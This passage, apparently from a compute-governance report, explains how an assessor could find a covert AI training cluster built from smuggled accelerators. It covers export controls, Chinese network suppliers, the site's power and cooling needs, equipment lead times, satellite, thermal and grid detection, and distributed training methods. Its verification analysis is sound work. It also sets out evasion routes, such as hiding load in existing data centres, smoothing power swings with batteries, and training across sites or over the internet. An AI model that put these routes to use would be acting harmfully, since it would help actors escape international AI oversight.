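Embargoes apply to whole countries and cover far more goods. According to Lenovo's *Export classification notice*, customers may re-export one 5A992 product anywhere except the embargoed countries in Country Group E:1, which include Iran and North Korea. Russia isn't in that group, but separate sanctions on it cover a wide range of ordinary electronics, so a switch listed as "anti-terrorism controls only" still can't go there freely. The licence exceptions for AI chips also exclude Russia, Belarus, Iran, Cuba and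 Syria, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2024).

North Korea faces the broadest ban. A 2017 United Nations Security Council resolution bars all member states, including China, from supplying it with goods in two large customs categories, machinery and electrical equipment, which include computers, switches and transceivers.

### Huawei's CloudMatrix as a test of Chinese supply

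Huawei's CloudMatrix 384, an AI system introduced in 2025, is the best evidence that China can supply a large network itself. It joins 384 of Huawei's Ascend 910C accelerators through a single scale-up network, whereas Nvidia's NVL72 joins 72. It fills 16 racks, 12 for accelerators and four for switches (Patel, Nishball and Xie (2025), in *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384*). Chinese companies call this kind of system a supernode.

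Huawei's CloudMatrix uses optical links where Nvidia uses copper. It contains 6,912 transceivers of 400 gigabits, or 18 per accelerator. The standard network for the example cluster has a third as many cable ends of that speed, six per accelerator. Patel and colleagues report that Nvidia had planned a similar optical system with 256 H100s in 2022, but dropped it as too expensive, power-hungry and unreliable. The CloudMatrix transceivers are linear, so they don't need the signal processors that China gets from American designers.

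The network partly makes up for slower chips. Each Ascend has about a third of the performance of an Nvidia Blackwell GPU, but the whole CloudMatrix reaches 300 petaflops at 16-bit precision, nearly twice as much as a GB200 NVL72. *Huawei's new AI CloudMatrix cluster beats Nvidia's GB200 by brute force* (Shilov) gives its power draw as 559 kilowatts, compared with 145 for the Nvidia system. For the same amount of calculation, Huawei's system uses 2.3 to 2.5 times as much power. About 54 CloudMatrix systems would equal the peak speed of the example's 16,384 H100s, and they would contain some 373,000 transceivers and draw 30 megawatts.

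Huawei's engineers have published evidence that the network works under heavy load. *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384* (Zuo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes running DeepSeek's R1, a mixture-of-experts model with 671 billion parameters. They spread the experts over as many as 320 processor dies, one on each, which requires constant traffic between the dies. Relative to its computing power, the system generated text faster than the H100 and H800 did in published results. The tests used a finished model, so they give little evidence of how well the network holds up during months of training.

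The system depends on foreign silicon, memory and chipmaking machines. According to Patel and colleagues, as of April 2025 every Ascend 910B and 910C that the US government and outside laboratories had examined contained silicon from TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer. Huawei had obtained about $500 million worth of TSMC wafers through another company, Sophgo. It had also stockpiled 13 million stacks of fast memory, mostly from Samsung in South Korea, enough for 1.6 million accelerators. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC was adding capacity with foreign machines, but China could not yet make the memory reliably, and CXMT, its most promising supplier, was still a year away from producing much of it.

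These foreign parts are in the accelerators, though, and an operator with smuggled Nvidia chips already has accelerators. That operator needs switches and transceivers from Chinese suppliers, and Patel and colleagues count domestic networking production among China's strengths. Nvidia servers can't connect to Huawei's scale-up network, which uses the company's own Unified Bus protocol. But the links between CloudMatrix systems use RoCE, an Ethernet extension that Nvidia servers also support, so a Chinese supplier that can build those links can also build a scale-out network for Nvidia servers.

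Huawei is also past the prototype stage. It had deployed more than 750 of the 384-accelerator systems by August 2026, according to a Chinese trade press report (陶, *从Atlas 950 SuperPoD真机首秀，看WAIC 2026释放的信号*, 2026). By mid-September the total was above 1,000 (TechNode, *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode*, 2026). If all of these are full size, they contain about 7 million transceivers. The example cluster's network has 98,304 cable ends of the same speed, about 1.4% as many.

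The next system, the Atlas 950, links 64 accelerators in each cabinet electrically and uses optical switches between cabinets. Huawei showed one with 1,024 accelerators in Shanghai in July 2026. 陶 gives a maximum of 8,192, but Xinhua's *中 화웨이, 차세대 AI 컴퓨팅 인프라 '성텅960슈퍼팟' 공개* (2026) puts the limit for that generation at 1,024 and says the Atlas 960 will raise it to 4,096. The smaller figure is safer because it matches what Huawei has shown publicly. The Atlas 960 converts signals to light a few centimetres from the accelerator, so counting plug-in transceivers would be of little use in estimating its size.

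Huawei's domestic competitors ZTE, Biren and Iluvatar CoreX showed supernodes at the same event as the Atlas 950. Li (2026) reports in *China AI compute race enters supernode era* that Chinese cloud providers and model developers are turning to such systems for large-scale training and for running models. This demand gives Chinese network suppliers a large legal market, in which an order from a covert cluster would be hard to notice.

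### How two buyers would fare

The table compares an operator in China with one in a state that has no electronics industry.

| Part | Operator in China | Operator in a state without an electronics industry |
|---|---|---|
| InfiniBand switches | Must import or buy second-hand; can use Ethernet instead | Must import or buy second-hand; can use Ethernet instead |
| Ethernet switches | Several domestic makers, though the fastest chips are American | Imports, with suppliers in several countries |
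| Network cards | Mostly American, but often already in the servers | The same |
| Optical transceivers | Among the world's largest makers are domestic | Imports, probably from China |
| Lasers and signal processors | A problem for the transceiver maker, who imports some of them | Arrive inside the transceivers |
| Fibre and copper cables | Domestic | Imports of common telecommunications goods |
| Servers without accelerators | Domestic | Imports |

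The Chinese operator could get nearly everything in China except InfiniBand switches and perhaps network cards. US export controls on network parts would raise the operator's costs and might force it to use slower switches, but probably wouldn't stop it from building the cluster. Foreign customs records would show little of what the operator bought.

If the second state is not under an embargo, it can legally buy Ethernet switches, transceivers and cables from American, Taiwanese or Chinese companies. But it has to import every part, and 49,152 transceivers could exceed several years of the country's normal imports. An assessor could look for such a jump in trade statistics. The state would also need foreign engineers to design and install the network, so more people would know about it.

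An embargoed state would have to obtain the same parts through diversion or from sellers willing to ignore the embargo. China would be the obvious source, because its companies make every major type of part and American law is less able to restrict goods without American content. Whether Chinese companies would sell depends mostly on the Chinese government.

A state on good terms with China may not need to assemble smuggled accelerators. Huawei opened its Ascend 950 cloud service to customers abroad on 30 November 2026, according to TechNode's *Huawei Cloud brings Ascend 950 AI computing service to overseas markets* (2026). Gibson's *Huawei shakes up AI with new server architecture* (2026) reports that the company also planned to launch its Atlas systems in Africa by the end of the year. A rented or complete system comes with its network, but Huawei would know who the customer was.

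If the United States and China both enforced an agreement like the one Scher and colleagues propose, the Chinese government could use sales records from Chinese suppliers to look for the first operator's cluster. The second state would lose its most likely source of switches and transceivers, and most of the other large makers are in the United States, Japan and Taiwan.

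## Work out the power and cooling equipment

The computing equipment in the example cluster would draw about 24 megawatts (MW). With cooling, the site would need about 29 MW, roughly the average use of 24,000 American homes. The power and cooling equipment is mostly ordinary industrial equipment, so an order for it reveals little. But once running, it takes up space and gives off heat day and night, so an assessor has some chance of finding the site.

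### The load, step by step

Nvidia (2023) lists the rated power of every component in a cluster of 127 H100 servers. Each server draws up to 10.2 kilowatts, and Nvidia notes that servers doing AI work run at or near this level continuously. Each 64-port InfiniBand switch draws up to 1.72 kilowatts. Storage, management servers and the switches that connect them add about half a kilowatt per GPU server. Scaling these figures up gives the load of the example cluster.

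| Part | Calculation | Power |
|---|---|---|
| GPU servers | 2,048 × 10.2 kW | 20.9 MW |
| Switches for training traffic | 1,280 × 1.72 kW | 2.2 MW |
| Storage and management | 2,048 × 0.505 kW | 1.0 MW |
| All computing equipment | | 24.1 MW |
| Cooling and power conversion | 20% of 24.1 MW | 4.8 MW |
| Whole site | | 29.0 MW |

The 20% for cooling and conversion depends on the building. Engineers measure this overhead by power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total electricity divided by the electricity that reaches the computing equipment. The International Energy Agency (IEA, 2026) gives a PUE of 1.1 to 1.2 for the best large data centres and 1.5 to 1.7 for older or company-run ones. In an older building, the example cluster would need 36 to 41 MW. The operator couldn't easily lower the PUE, because it depends largely on choices made at construction.

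Patel and Nishball estimate that the computing equipment for 100,000 H100s draws 150 MW, or 24.6 MW for 16,384. The agreement is weak confirmation because both estimates start from 10.2 kilowatts per server. Halving the switches' power would lower the total for computing equipment by less than 5%.

The site's electricity would cost about $20 million a year at 7.8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the price Patel and Nishball use. That is about 5% of what a legal buyer would pay for the servers.

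### What changes with Blackwell racks

The same number of Blackwell accelerators needs more power. Nvidia budgets 1.2 MW for a group of eight GB200 racks, which hold 576 GPUs. The 228 racks needed for 16,384 accelerators would draw about 34 MW, and the whole facility would draw about 41 MW at a PUE of 1.2.

But each of these GPUs has about 2.5 times the peak 16-bit speed of an H100. About 90 racks would match the speed of 16,384 H100s and need only 13.5 MW, or 16 MW with cooling. An assessor who knows only that 16,384 H100-equivalents are missing should therefore look for sites that draw anywhere from 16 to 29 MW. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, assumes 1 MW per 1,000 H100-equivalents. This is about right for GB200 racks but too low for actual H100s, which need nearly 1.8 MW per thousand.

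H100 servers are much easier to fit into an existing building than GB200 racks. Nvidia recommends four servers per rack, which takes 512 racks at 40.8 kilowatts each, but an operator with weaker cooling can put one in each rack and use 2,048 racks. The extra floor space requires longer cables, and Nvidia's limit for the usual optical cable between a server and its first switch is 50 metres. A GB200 rack draws about three times as much power as four H100 servers and needs liquid cooling, so many older buildings would need new pipes and pumps.

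### What the site needs

Electricity from the grid usually arrives at a voltage far too high for servers. A main transformer lowers it for distribution around the site, and smaller transformers near the racks lower it again, to about 415 volts. Switchgear (large switches and circuit breakers) directs the power and cuts off faulty sections. The quantities below assume common unit sizes, but an operator could choose others.

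| Equipment | Rough quantity for the H100 cluster |
|---|---|
| Grid connection | 29 MW |
| Main transformers | Two of 40 megavolt-amperes (MVA), one of them a spare |
| Distribution transformers | 13 of 2.5 MVA |
| Switchgear | One set at each voltage |
| Battery backup (UPS) | 24 MW for full cover |
| Diesel backup generators | 12 of 2.5 MW |
| Rack power units | 1,536, three for each of 512 racks |
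| Chillers | 17, each removing 1.5 MW of heat |

The backup equipment is partly optional. Nvidia's *Electrical Specifications* calls for batteries and generators behind every power feed, and for three feeds to each rack. An H100 server has six power supplies and needs four of them to run, so with only two feeds, losing one would shut it down. The third feed is meant for sites where an interruption would cause permanent loss of work. A training run can restart from a checkpoint, so an operator in a hurry could accept some power cuts and leave out much of this equipment. A lack of generators is therefore not enough for an assessor to rule out a building.

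Batteries can also steady the load of an AI data centre. The accelerators all calculate at once and then all wait, so the load can repeatedly swing by more than half its rated capacity within a second, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. In the example, that would be a swing of 12 MW or more, which could disturb a weak grid or a small power plant unless batteries or the training software smoothed it.

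These swings also make on-site generation expensive. The IEA calculates that a data centre running on its own gas plant must install 30% to 70% more capacity than it needs, or 38 to 49 MW in total for the example site. Diesel generators could also run the site, but they would burn about 190,000 litres a day, enough to fill five or six road tankers.

Cooling an H100 cluster mostly means moving air. Nvidia's minimum of 4.4 cubic metres of air per minute for each kilowatt comes to about 107,000 cubic metres per minute for the whole cluster, enough to replace the air in a large warehouse every minute. In a typical design, the warm air passes over pipes of cold water, and chillers remove the heat from the water and release it outdoors. H100 servers can take in air of up to 30°C near sea level, so in a cool climate filtered outside air could replace many of the chillers.

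GB200 racks need this air cooling too, but also heat exchangers that pass the heat from their liquid coolant to the building's water loop.

### How long the equipment takes to arrive

The wait for a transformer in the United States has grown in four years from about six months to more than two years, according to Tuddenham (2026), in *JPMorgan pegs the U.S. grid fix at $1 trillion*. Many articles, including The Next Web's *US power firms scramble for transformers and turbines*, present an average of 128 weeks as current, but the law firm Foley & Lardner traces that number to a survey from the second quarter of 2025. Rystad Energy's newer *Grid Equipment Market Outlook* (2026) reports waits of more than 12 months for most power transformers and more than 24 months for the largest.

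The example cluster needs about 30 MVA, while American statistics usually reserve the term "large power transformer" for units of 100 MVA or more. The wait for its transformers would probably be closer to one year than to the three to five years that The Next Web gives for the biggest units. The two main transformers total 80 MVA, a tiny order compared with the nearly 200,000 MVA of annual capacity that Rystad Energy expected manufacturers to add in 2026.

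Transformer shortages could get worse. Tuddenham describes a forecast from a Johns Hopkins University study that the United States will be almost 15% short of transformers by 2030 if electricity demand stays high, and about 25% short if trade is also disrupted. If demand grows modestly, supply would be sufficient.

The Next Web describes the American supply of switchgear as "effectively spoken for". The American Public Power Association cites an estimate by the consultancy Wood Mackenzie that lead times for critical electrical components in data centres are 18 to 36 months. A single part can also delay an order. The wait for bushings, the insulated fittings that carry current through a transformer's casing, is about two years, according to Sonal Patel (2026) in *Can U.S. High-Voltage Grid Equipment Supply Keep Pace With 765-kV Expansion*.

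Gas turbines take longest, about five years according to IEA figures repeated in the newsletter article *The IEA Weighs in*. Orders rose by 70% in 2025, and large buyers now reserve turbines early. Chevron ordered seven from the American company GE Vernova about two years before signing the contract to sell their electricity to Microsoft, according to Global Data Center Hub's *The Four-Year Wait for a Transformer* (2026). An operator who needs only 40 or 50 MW has other choices, such as piston engines or temporary turbines like those xAI used in Memphis.

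These waits all apply to new equipment, so a site that already has a suitable grid connection avoids most of them. Patel and Nishball report that xAI chose an old factory for its cluster because it had few other options. Applying for a new connection also creates a record of the place and the applicant, although a 29-megawatt application would be easy to overlook in a queue like the one in Texas. Large projects asking to connect there, mostly data centres, totalled more than 230 gigawatts in January 2026, against a record peak demand of 85 gigawatts.

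### Which buyers can get it at home

China makes about 60% of the world's transformers, according to *China Logs Record Transformer Exports Driven by AI Computing Boom* (Pan, 2026). *Role as transformer producer enhanced* (Zheng, 2026) cites the IEA for the same share of production capacity. An operator in China could buy transformers, switchgear, batteries and chillers from domestic companies, probably with a shorter wait than in the United States. Pan quotes the China president of Hitachi Energy, the largest transformer maker, who expects Chinese suppliers to keep delivering well despite the global shortage.

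The United States is in a weaker position for transformers than for turbines. It imports about 80% of its large power transformers, mainly from Mexico and South Korea, according to Zhao's *美国电网设备短缺加剧，变压器交货周期创历史新高*. The Asia Business Daily's *Large and Medium Transformer Exports Surpass USD 1 Billion* reports that South Korea's exports of large transformers passed $1 billion in the first ten months of 2025.

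| Equipment | Main producing countries | Operator in China | Operator in a state without heavy industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformers | China, South Korea, Germany, Japan | Domestic | Imports, often from China |
| Switchgear | China, Germany, France, Switzerland, Japan, United States | Domestic | Imports |
| Gas turbines | United States, Germany, Japan | Some domestic models, otherwise imports | Imports |
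| Diesel generators, batteries and chillers | China, United States, Japan and many others | Domestic | Imports |

Importing these goods attracts little attention. China exported $8.9 billion worth of transformers in 2025 at an average price of $28,200, which implies about 315,000 units, and the example site needs only 15. Southeast Asia, the Middle East and Africa are among the main markets, and a 40 MVA transformer could also serve a town, a mine or a solar farm. North Korea is an exception because the United Nations ban covers everything in the table.

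### What satellite and thermal images can show

The servers are indoors, so analysts look for the equipment around the building. In *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, the Federation of American Scientists (FAS) describes how this equipment looks in satellite images. Substations appear as flat lots with steel frames and transformers, gas turbines have round exhaust stacks, and backup generators look like rows of long pale boxes. Cooling towers have large circular fans. Analysts can recognise most of these features when each pixel covers 50 centimetres or less, but the small fans on air-cooled chillers usually require pixels smaller than 30 centimetres.

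The method works best during construction. In April 2025 the company Khazna announced that the steel structures of its 100 MW data centre in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, were complete. Images from the same month show that builders hadn't finished the foundations. If an operator moves into an existing building, analysts have no construction sequence to follow.

A satellite is unlikely to find a site that draws **about 10 MW**. That is enough power for about 5,700 H100s, roughly a third of the example's stock, and the equipment can fit in an ordinary commercial building. The electricity company would notice the load, but *How to Catch a GPU* points out that many other sites look the same in the company's records. The paper cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low because it misses many company-owned and Chinese sites.

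For a site of about 30 MW, the size of the example, images could help confirm a suspicion. Seventeen chillers and a substation are easy to see if they are outdoors and the analyst already has an address. But FAS limits its method to sites of at least 50 to 100 MW, and warns that even larger ones may be impossible to identify without knowing where to look.

Images would also give only a rough estimate of a site's size. Epoch AI used cooling equipment to estimate the power of xAI's Colossus at 200 to 500 MW, for a site with an expected capacity of 300 MW. The same proportional error on a 30 MW site would give a range of 20 to 50 MW, or 11,000 to 28,000 H100s. The method fails for some designs because the chillers are indoors or the cooling equipment has no distinctive shape.

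A site drawing **about 150 MW**, enough for roughly 85,000 H100s, is very hard to hide. Patel and Nishball wrote in 2024 that no single data-centre building could take a new cluster of this size. Colossus had an 8 MW substation next to it, and the utility had to add one of about 150 MW and then another of similar size. Aerial photographs from early 2025 show 35 gas turbines there, although xAI had sought permits for only 15. The IEA already uses satellites to track the growth of large AI data centres.

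Satellite images don't show what a data centre's computers are doing. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says the images are unlikely to distinguish AI data centres from others, and may not always distinguish data centres from factories. It names cooling equipment as a possible way to tell the difference.

Thermal images offer another clue, because a data centre that runs constantly may stay within a narrow temperature range all day. Khazna's plans for Ajman imply a computing load of about 1 kilowatt per square metre of the site, which is similar to strong midday sunshine but continues at night. HotSat-2, the newest commercial thermal satellite, launched in March 2026. Its 3.5-metre pixels should be small enough to show a warm roof or a bank of chillers at a 30 MW site. FAS recommends research on this method but hasn't tested it. Thermal cameras measure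 surface temperature, but most of the heat leaves as warm air or water vapour, so a well-insulated roof could look unremarkable.

### Whether another business could explain the load

Many factories use 30 MW, so the total alone doesn't show that a building contains computers. The assessor should check whether the claimed business fits the electricity use. A factory needs raw materials, sends out products and usually uses less power when a shift ends or a production line stops. A building that draws 30 MW day and night with few lorries and few workers is more likely to contain computers. Those computers could still have a legitimate use, and a cryptocurrency mine is especially hard to distinguish from a training cluster because its machines also run constantly.

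Detailed electricity records could distinguish training from other computing. Training makes the load rise and fall within seconds, while most computers that serve many users at once have a smoother load. Ordinary billing meters wouldn't show these swings because they average the load over many minutes. The assessor would need fast measurements at the substation and the electricity company's cooperation, and on-site batteries could still hide the pattern.

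Without that cooperation, electricity records are of little use. They also miss sites that generate their own power, though the fuel deliveries or gas pipeline and the exhaust stacks are visible. *How to Catch a GPU* recommends combining power measurements with images, since a building that looks ordinary from above may use an unusually large amount of electricity. It describes power monitoring as especially helpful for underground sites, where cameras show little.

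A cluster is hardest to detect in an existing data centre. If the operator replaces 24 MW of old servers with the missing ones, the substation, chillers and electricity bill could all stay the same. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests inspecting data centres for hidden rooms, and says satellite images would probably help most when combined with inspections of suspect sites. An inspector can also add up the rated power of the owner's declared equipment and compare the total with the meter reading. At a site with a PUE of 1.2, declared equipment rated at 60 MW accounts for up to 72 MW. If the meter shows 100 MW, the inspector still has to account for at least 28 MW, nearly the whole load of the example cluster.

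## Test whether a weaker network would be enough

An operator who can't get 1,280 switches might still train a large model on a weaker network. How much this slows training depends on how long the accelerators spend exchanging data compared with calculating, and an assessor can estimate both times.

### How long one exchange takes

The gradients of a model with 70 billion parameters take up 140 GB at 16 bits each. In a ring AllReduce among many copies of the model, each copy sends nearly twice that, about 280 GB, at every update. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) counts about 235,000 updates in the training of DeepSeek's V3 model, so the table uses that number for a full run.

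| Link from each copy | One exchange | 235,000 exchanges |
|---|---|---|
| Eight 400-gigabit ports | 0.7 seconds | 2 days |
| One 400-gigabit port | 5.6 seconds | 15 days |
| 10 gigabits per second | 3.7 minutes | 20 months |
| 1 gigabit per second | 37 minutes | 17 years |
| 100 megabits per second | 6.2 hours | 167 years |

These times assume that each of the 2,048 servers holds one copy of the model and that every link runs at full speed in both directions. Using 32-bit gradients would double the times. An H100 server doesn't have enough memory for everything that goes with a copy of this size, so the servers would have to split up the running averages that guide the update. Splitting them doesn't add traffic.

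The calculation alone would take about 11 days. DeepSeek used up to 63 million tokens per update, or 31,000 per server, which each server would process in four seconds at 40% of peak speed. With eight ports per server, the exchanges would add at most two days, and less if they overlapped with the backward pass. With one port per server, each exchange would take longer than the calculation, and the run would take 1.4 to 2 times as long, depending on the overlap. At 100 megabits per second, the servers would wait six hours after every four seconds of work.

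The operator could exchange gradients less often by using more text per update, but beyond an amount called the critical batch size, extra text barely improves the update. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* cites research in which this limit grows roughly with the square root of the total training text. Scaling down its estimate for a much larger run gives a limit of about 95 million tokens per update for V3, which was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That is only about 1.5 times what DeepSeek used.

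### Slower links inside the server

DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, whose NVLink is less than half as fast as an H100's, but gave every GPU its own 400-gigabit InfiniBand card. NVLink was therefore about four times as fast as InfiniBand, compared with nine times on an H100.

DeepSeek's engineers avoided tensor parallelism during training because a weaker network would have slowed it most. According to *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), they divided the model into 16 pipeline stages and spread the experts in each layer over 64 GPUs in eight servers. Each token goes to eight of a layer's 256 experts, plus one that every token uses. Sending the tokens out and collecting the results took about as long as the calculation, so the GPUs would have been idle about half the time if they had waited for each transfer to finish.

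To reduce this traffic, DeepSeek limited the eight experts for each token to at most four servers. The token crosses the InfiniBand network once for each server, and NVLink then passes it to the right GPUs. Without the limit, it could need to cross eight times.

The engineers also wrote a schedule, DualPipe, that handles two pieces of text at once, so that a GPU can calculate for one while data for the other is in transit. But each GPU then has to keep two copies of its share of the parameters, and up to 20 of its 132 processing units move data instead of calculating.

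With these changes, V3 trained at close to normal speed. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* reports that each update took 19.9 seconds, including about two seconds of idle time while the pipeline filled and emptied. The GPUs reached 39% to 44% of their peak 16-bit speed, depending on how one counts the operations. This is similar to the 40% that Patel and Nishball give for very large H100 runs, but the comparison somewhat overstates the H800s' efficiency, because V3 did most of its calculation at 8 bits, which the chips can do twice as fast. Even so, the cluster finished the training in about 54 days.

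DeepSeek made up for V3's slow NVLink with a full-speed scale-out network, so V3 doesn't show that an operator can do without switches. With one network card per server, as in Fire-Flyer 2, tokens would have taken about eight times as long to reach their experts and return, and the run would probably have lasted more than a year. An operator with so little bandwidth would do better to train a model that doesn't use experts on distant servers.

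Replacing InfiniBand with Ethernet would do much less harm. In DeepSeek's measurements, a small message between servers on different leaf switches took 5.6 microseconds over Ethernet with RoCE and 3.7 over InfiniBand. Moving 32 tokens to their experts and back takes about 120 microseconds, so the extra 2 microseconds would make little difference, and even less in training, which moves thousands of tokens at a time.

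### Joining sites with fast fibre

An operator who has the network parts but no single building with 29 MW could split the cluster between sites. If the link between the sites is fast enough, the training method doesn't have to change.

Epoch AI analysed an extreme case, a 10-gigawatt training run spread across 23 American sites on a 4,800-kilometre network of dedicated fibre. The model has 72 trillion parameters, and the sites exchange gradients at every update. These exchanges would lengthen the run by at most 5%. The fibre and its switches would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centres.

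Distance adds delay however fast the link is. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) puts the round trip between the American coasts at 43 milliseconds, plus equipment delays, and says this would be hard to overcome in standard training. Epoch AI was more optimistic in a more recent calculation, because each update takes several seconds and the signal delay is only 24 milliseconds. Nvidia has also tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centres 1,000 kilometres apart.

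A 70-billion-parameter model has about a thousandth as many gradients as Epoch AI's example, so it would need a link of only about 6 terabits per second. A single pair of fibres can carry that with standard equipment. If an assessor suspects that an operator has split a cluster across buildings, telecommunications companies may be able to say who leases whole fibres between them.

### Exchanging less often

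Ordinary internet connections are far too slow for an exchange at every update. Researchers have therefore developed methods in which groups of accelerators train separately for a while and then combine their results. The best known is DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication", which Google DeepMind published in 2023. It works in rounds:

1. Every group starts with the same parameters.
2. Each group trains alone on its own text for a fixed number of updates, called local steps.
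3. It subtracts its new parameters from the ones it started with. The difference plays the part of a gradient.
4. The groups exchange these differences and average them.
5. Each group applies the average to the starting parameters, along with part of the change from earlier rounds, and begins the next round.

Only the fourth step uses the link between groups, so taking 500 local steps between exchanges cuts the traffic by a factor of 500. *DiLoCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2023) found that eight groups trained this way did as well as with an exchange at every update. In the example with a 100-megabit line, the exchanges would take four months instead of 167 years, which is still much longer than the 11 days of calculation.

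Later versions reduce the traffic further. Groups can send the parameters in fragments at different times, which spreads the load and lets the accelerators keep calculating. They can also round each number to fewer bits or send only the largest changes. They usually record what they left out and add it to a later message, a technique called error feedback.

However, the groups' copies of the model diverge between exchanges, and averaging them loses some of the progress. Based on experiments published in 2025, Epoch AI estimates that training with eight groups instead of one takes 1.5 times as much computation to reach the same result. If every further eightfold increase multiplies the computation by 1.5 again, 2,048 groups of one server each would need about 4.4 times as much as a single group, and 10,000 groups about six times. Nobody has tested this at anything like that scale.

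Newer results for eight groups are better. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) compared eight groups with ordinary training on models of 2, 5 and 9 billion parameters and found about the same quality at each size. A central program collects the fragments without waiting for every group. In a test that mixed two generations of Google's TPU chips, whose speeds differed by at least 18%, no group had to wait for the slowest. The method could therefore suit a smuggled stock that contains several types of accelerator.

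That result depended on careful tuning. When the central program merged fragments as soon as any one group was ready, the average score on image tests fell from 37.6% to 25.7%. Waiting slightly longer, so that more groups could contribute, brought it back up to 37.0%.

### The largest runs so far

*Decoupled DiLoCo* (Douillard, 2026) reports that Google has also used the method between real sites, training a 12-billion-parameter model across four regions of the United States over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second. Training was more than 20 times as fast as conventional training over the same kind of link. In a simulation with eight data centres, the method needed 0.84 gigabits per second instead of 198. Scaled in proportion to model size, a 405-billion-parameter model would need 70 to 170 gigabits per second between sites if each update took as long, which is less than one port on an H100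 server can carry.

*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest training run over ordinary internet connections. Volunteers, who could join and leave freely, trained the 72-billion-parameter model of the same name on 1.1 trillion tokens. Up to 20 took part in each round, each with at least eight B200 GPUs. After 30 local steps, every participant uploaded its model changes to online storage and downloaded everyone else's.

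To compress their changes, the groups sent only the 64 largest numbers from each block of 4,096. They rounded each of these to 2 bits and used 12 more bits to record its position. This made the data 146 times smaller than a full set of 32-bit numbers.

Lidin and colleagues report 70 seconds of communication for every 20 minutes of calculation, so the GPUs spent 94.5% of the time in the calculation phase. They give maximum connection speeds of 500 megabits per second for downloads and 110 for uploads. The 70 seconds is hard to reconcile with those speeds. Even after compression, each participant has about 2 GB to upload, which takes more than two minutes at 110 megabits per second. Downloading the same amount from each of the 19 other participants takes ten minutes at 500 megabits per second. The 70 seconds would make sense if the limits applied to each GPU separately, which would give a participant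 with eight GPUs about 4 gigabits per second for downloads. If they applied to the whole server, the GPUs would spend little more than 60% of the time in the calculation phase.

The 94.5% also leaves out inefficiency within the calculation phase. Eight B200s processed about 9,800 tokens per second during those 20 minutes, roughly a quarter of what their peak speed would allow, compared with the usual 40%.

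The table compares Covenant-72B with two earlier internet runs and with K2, a model of similar size that the LLM360 project trained in an ordinary cluster. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of general knowledge on which guessing scores 25%. The times for the example cluster assume a full-speed network.

| Model | Parameters | Tokens | Training | Time on the example cluster | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
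| INTELLECT-1 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | Internet | 3 hours | 32.7% |
| Consilience | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | Internet | 12 hours | 24.2% |
| Covenant-72B | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | Internet | 20 hours | 67.1% |
| K2 | 65 billion | 1.4 trillion | One cluster | 24 hours | 65.5% |

Covenant-72B did better than K2 on three of seven tests and worse on the other four. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison isn't fully controlled, because the models used different text and training recipes. The result still suggests that training over the internet can produce a model of this size about as good as one from an ordinary cluster. Consilience is a warning, though, because it used nearly five times as much computing as INTELLECT-1 and scored no better than chance.

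All of these runs are small compared with what 16,384 accelerators could handle. Llama 3.1 405B took about 80 times as much computing as Covenant-72B. Epoch AI wrote in December 2025 that the largest internet runs were about 1,000 times smaller than the largest conventional ones. It expected the main obstacle to be gathering enough accelerators, rather than the slow connections, and a buyer of smuggled accelerators has already gathered them.

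Covenant's exchange method would not work unchanged for thousands of groups, because each participant downloads the changes from all the others. With 2,048 participants, each would download about 4 TB per round. *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*, a 2026 conference paper, also describes the exchange in the original DiLoCo as heavy on bandwidth and easily disrupted by slow machines. Rahman (2026), in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?*, estimates that training over slow connections costs about three times as much as centralised training at one level of compute, but this estimate extrapolates beyond any demonstrated run.

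### The limit on model size

In DiLoCo, each group has to hold the whole model and everything needed to update it. At 16 bytes per parameter, the 640 GB on eight H100s is enough for 40 billion parameters, before counting intermediate results. Covenant's participants fitted 72 billion on eight B200s, which have more memory, partly by moving data out of the GPUs when it wasn't needed there. A cluster of H100 servers with no fast links between them could therefore have plenty of computing power for a 405-billion-parameter model but too little memory in each server to hold it.

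The operator could divide the model between servers, using pipeline parallelism over slow links. This becomes easier as models grow, because widening a layer increases its computation faster than the amount of data it passes on. According to Epoch AI, the company Pluralis has compressed that data by up to 100 times and trained a model with 8 billion parameters this way. Scaling this to 405 billion parameters would be a large step.

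Larger groups avoid the problem but need switches. Eight groups of 2,048 accelerators, each with its own full-speed two-layer network, would need 768 switches in total, the same number that DeepSeek's eight-plane design uses to connect all 16,384 accelerators. Low-communication training therefore saves many switches only if the groups are much smaller, which means smaller models and more drift.

### Why reinforcement learning needs less

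Everything so far concerns pretraining, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Developers then improve the model with reinforcement learning, in which it writes many answers to a problem, a program scores them, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the better answers more likely.

Writing the answers takes most of the GPU time, and each server can do it alone. The servers send back text, perhaps tens of kilobytes for a long answer, instead of gradients. From time to time they also download the updated model, which is 64 GB for a model with 32 billion parameters. That takes under a minute at 10 gigabits per second and about an hour and a half at 100 megabits per second. The servers don't have to wait for the download, because training still works if they write answers with a version of the model that is two to five updates old.

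The company Prime Intellect used this approach for INTELLECT-2, which Epoch AI described in late 2025 as the largest reinforcement-learning run over the internet. The run combined answers from more than 800 machines, and the machines that generated answers used four times as much computing as those that updated the model. If the example cluster divided its work in the same way, only about 3,300 of its 16,384 accelerators would need a fast network. Connecting those in the eight-plane design would take about 150 switches instead of 768.

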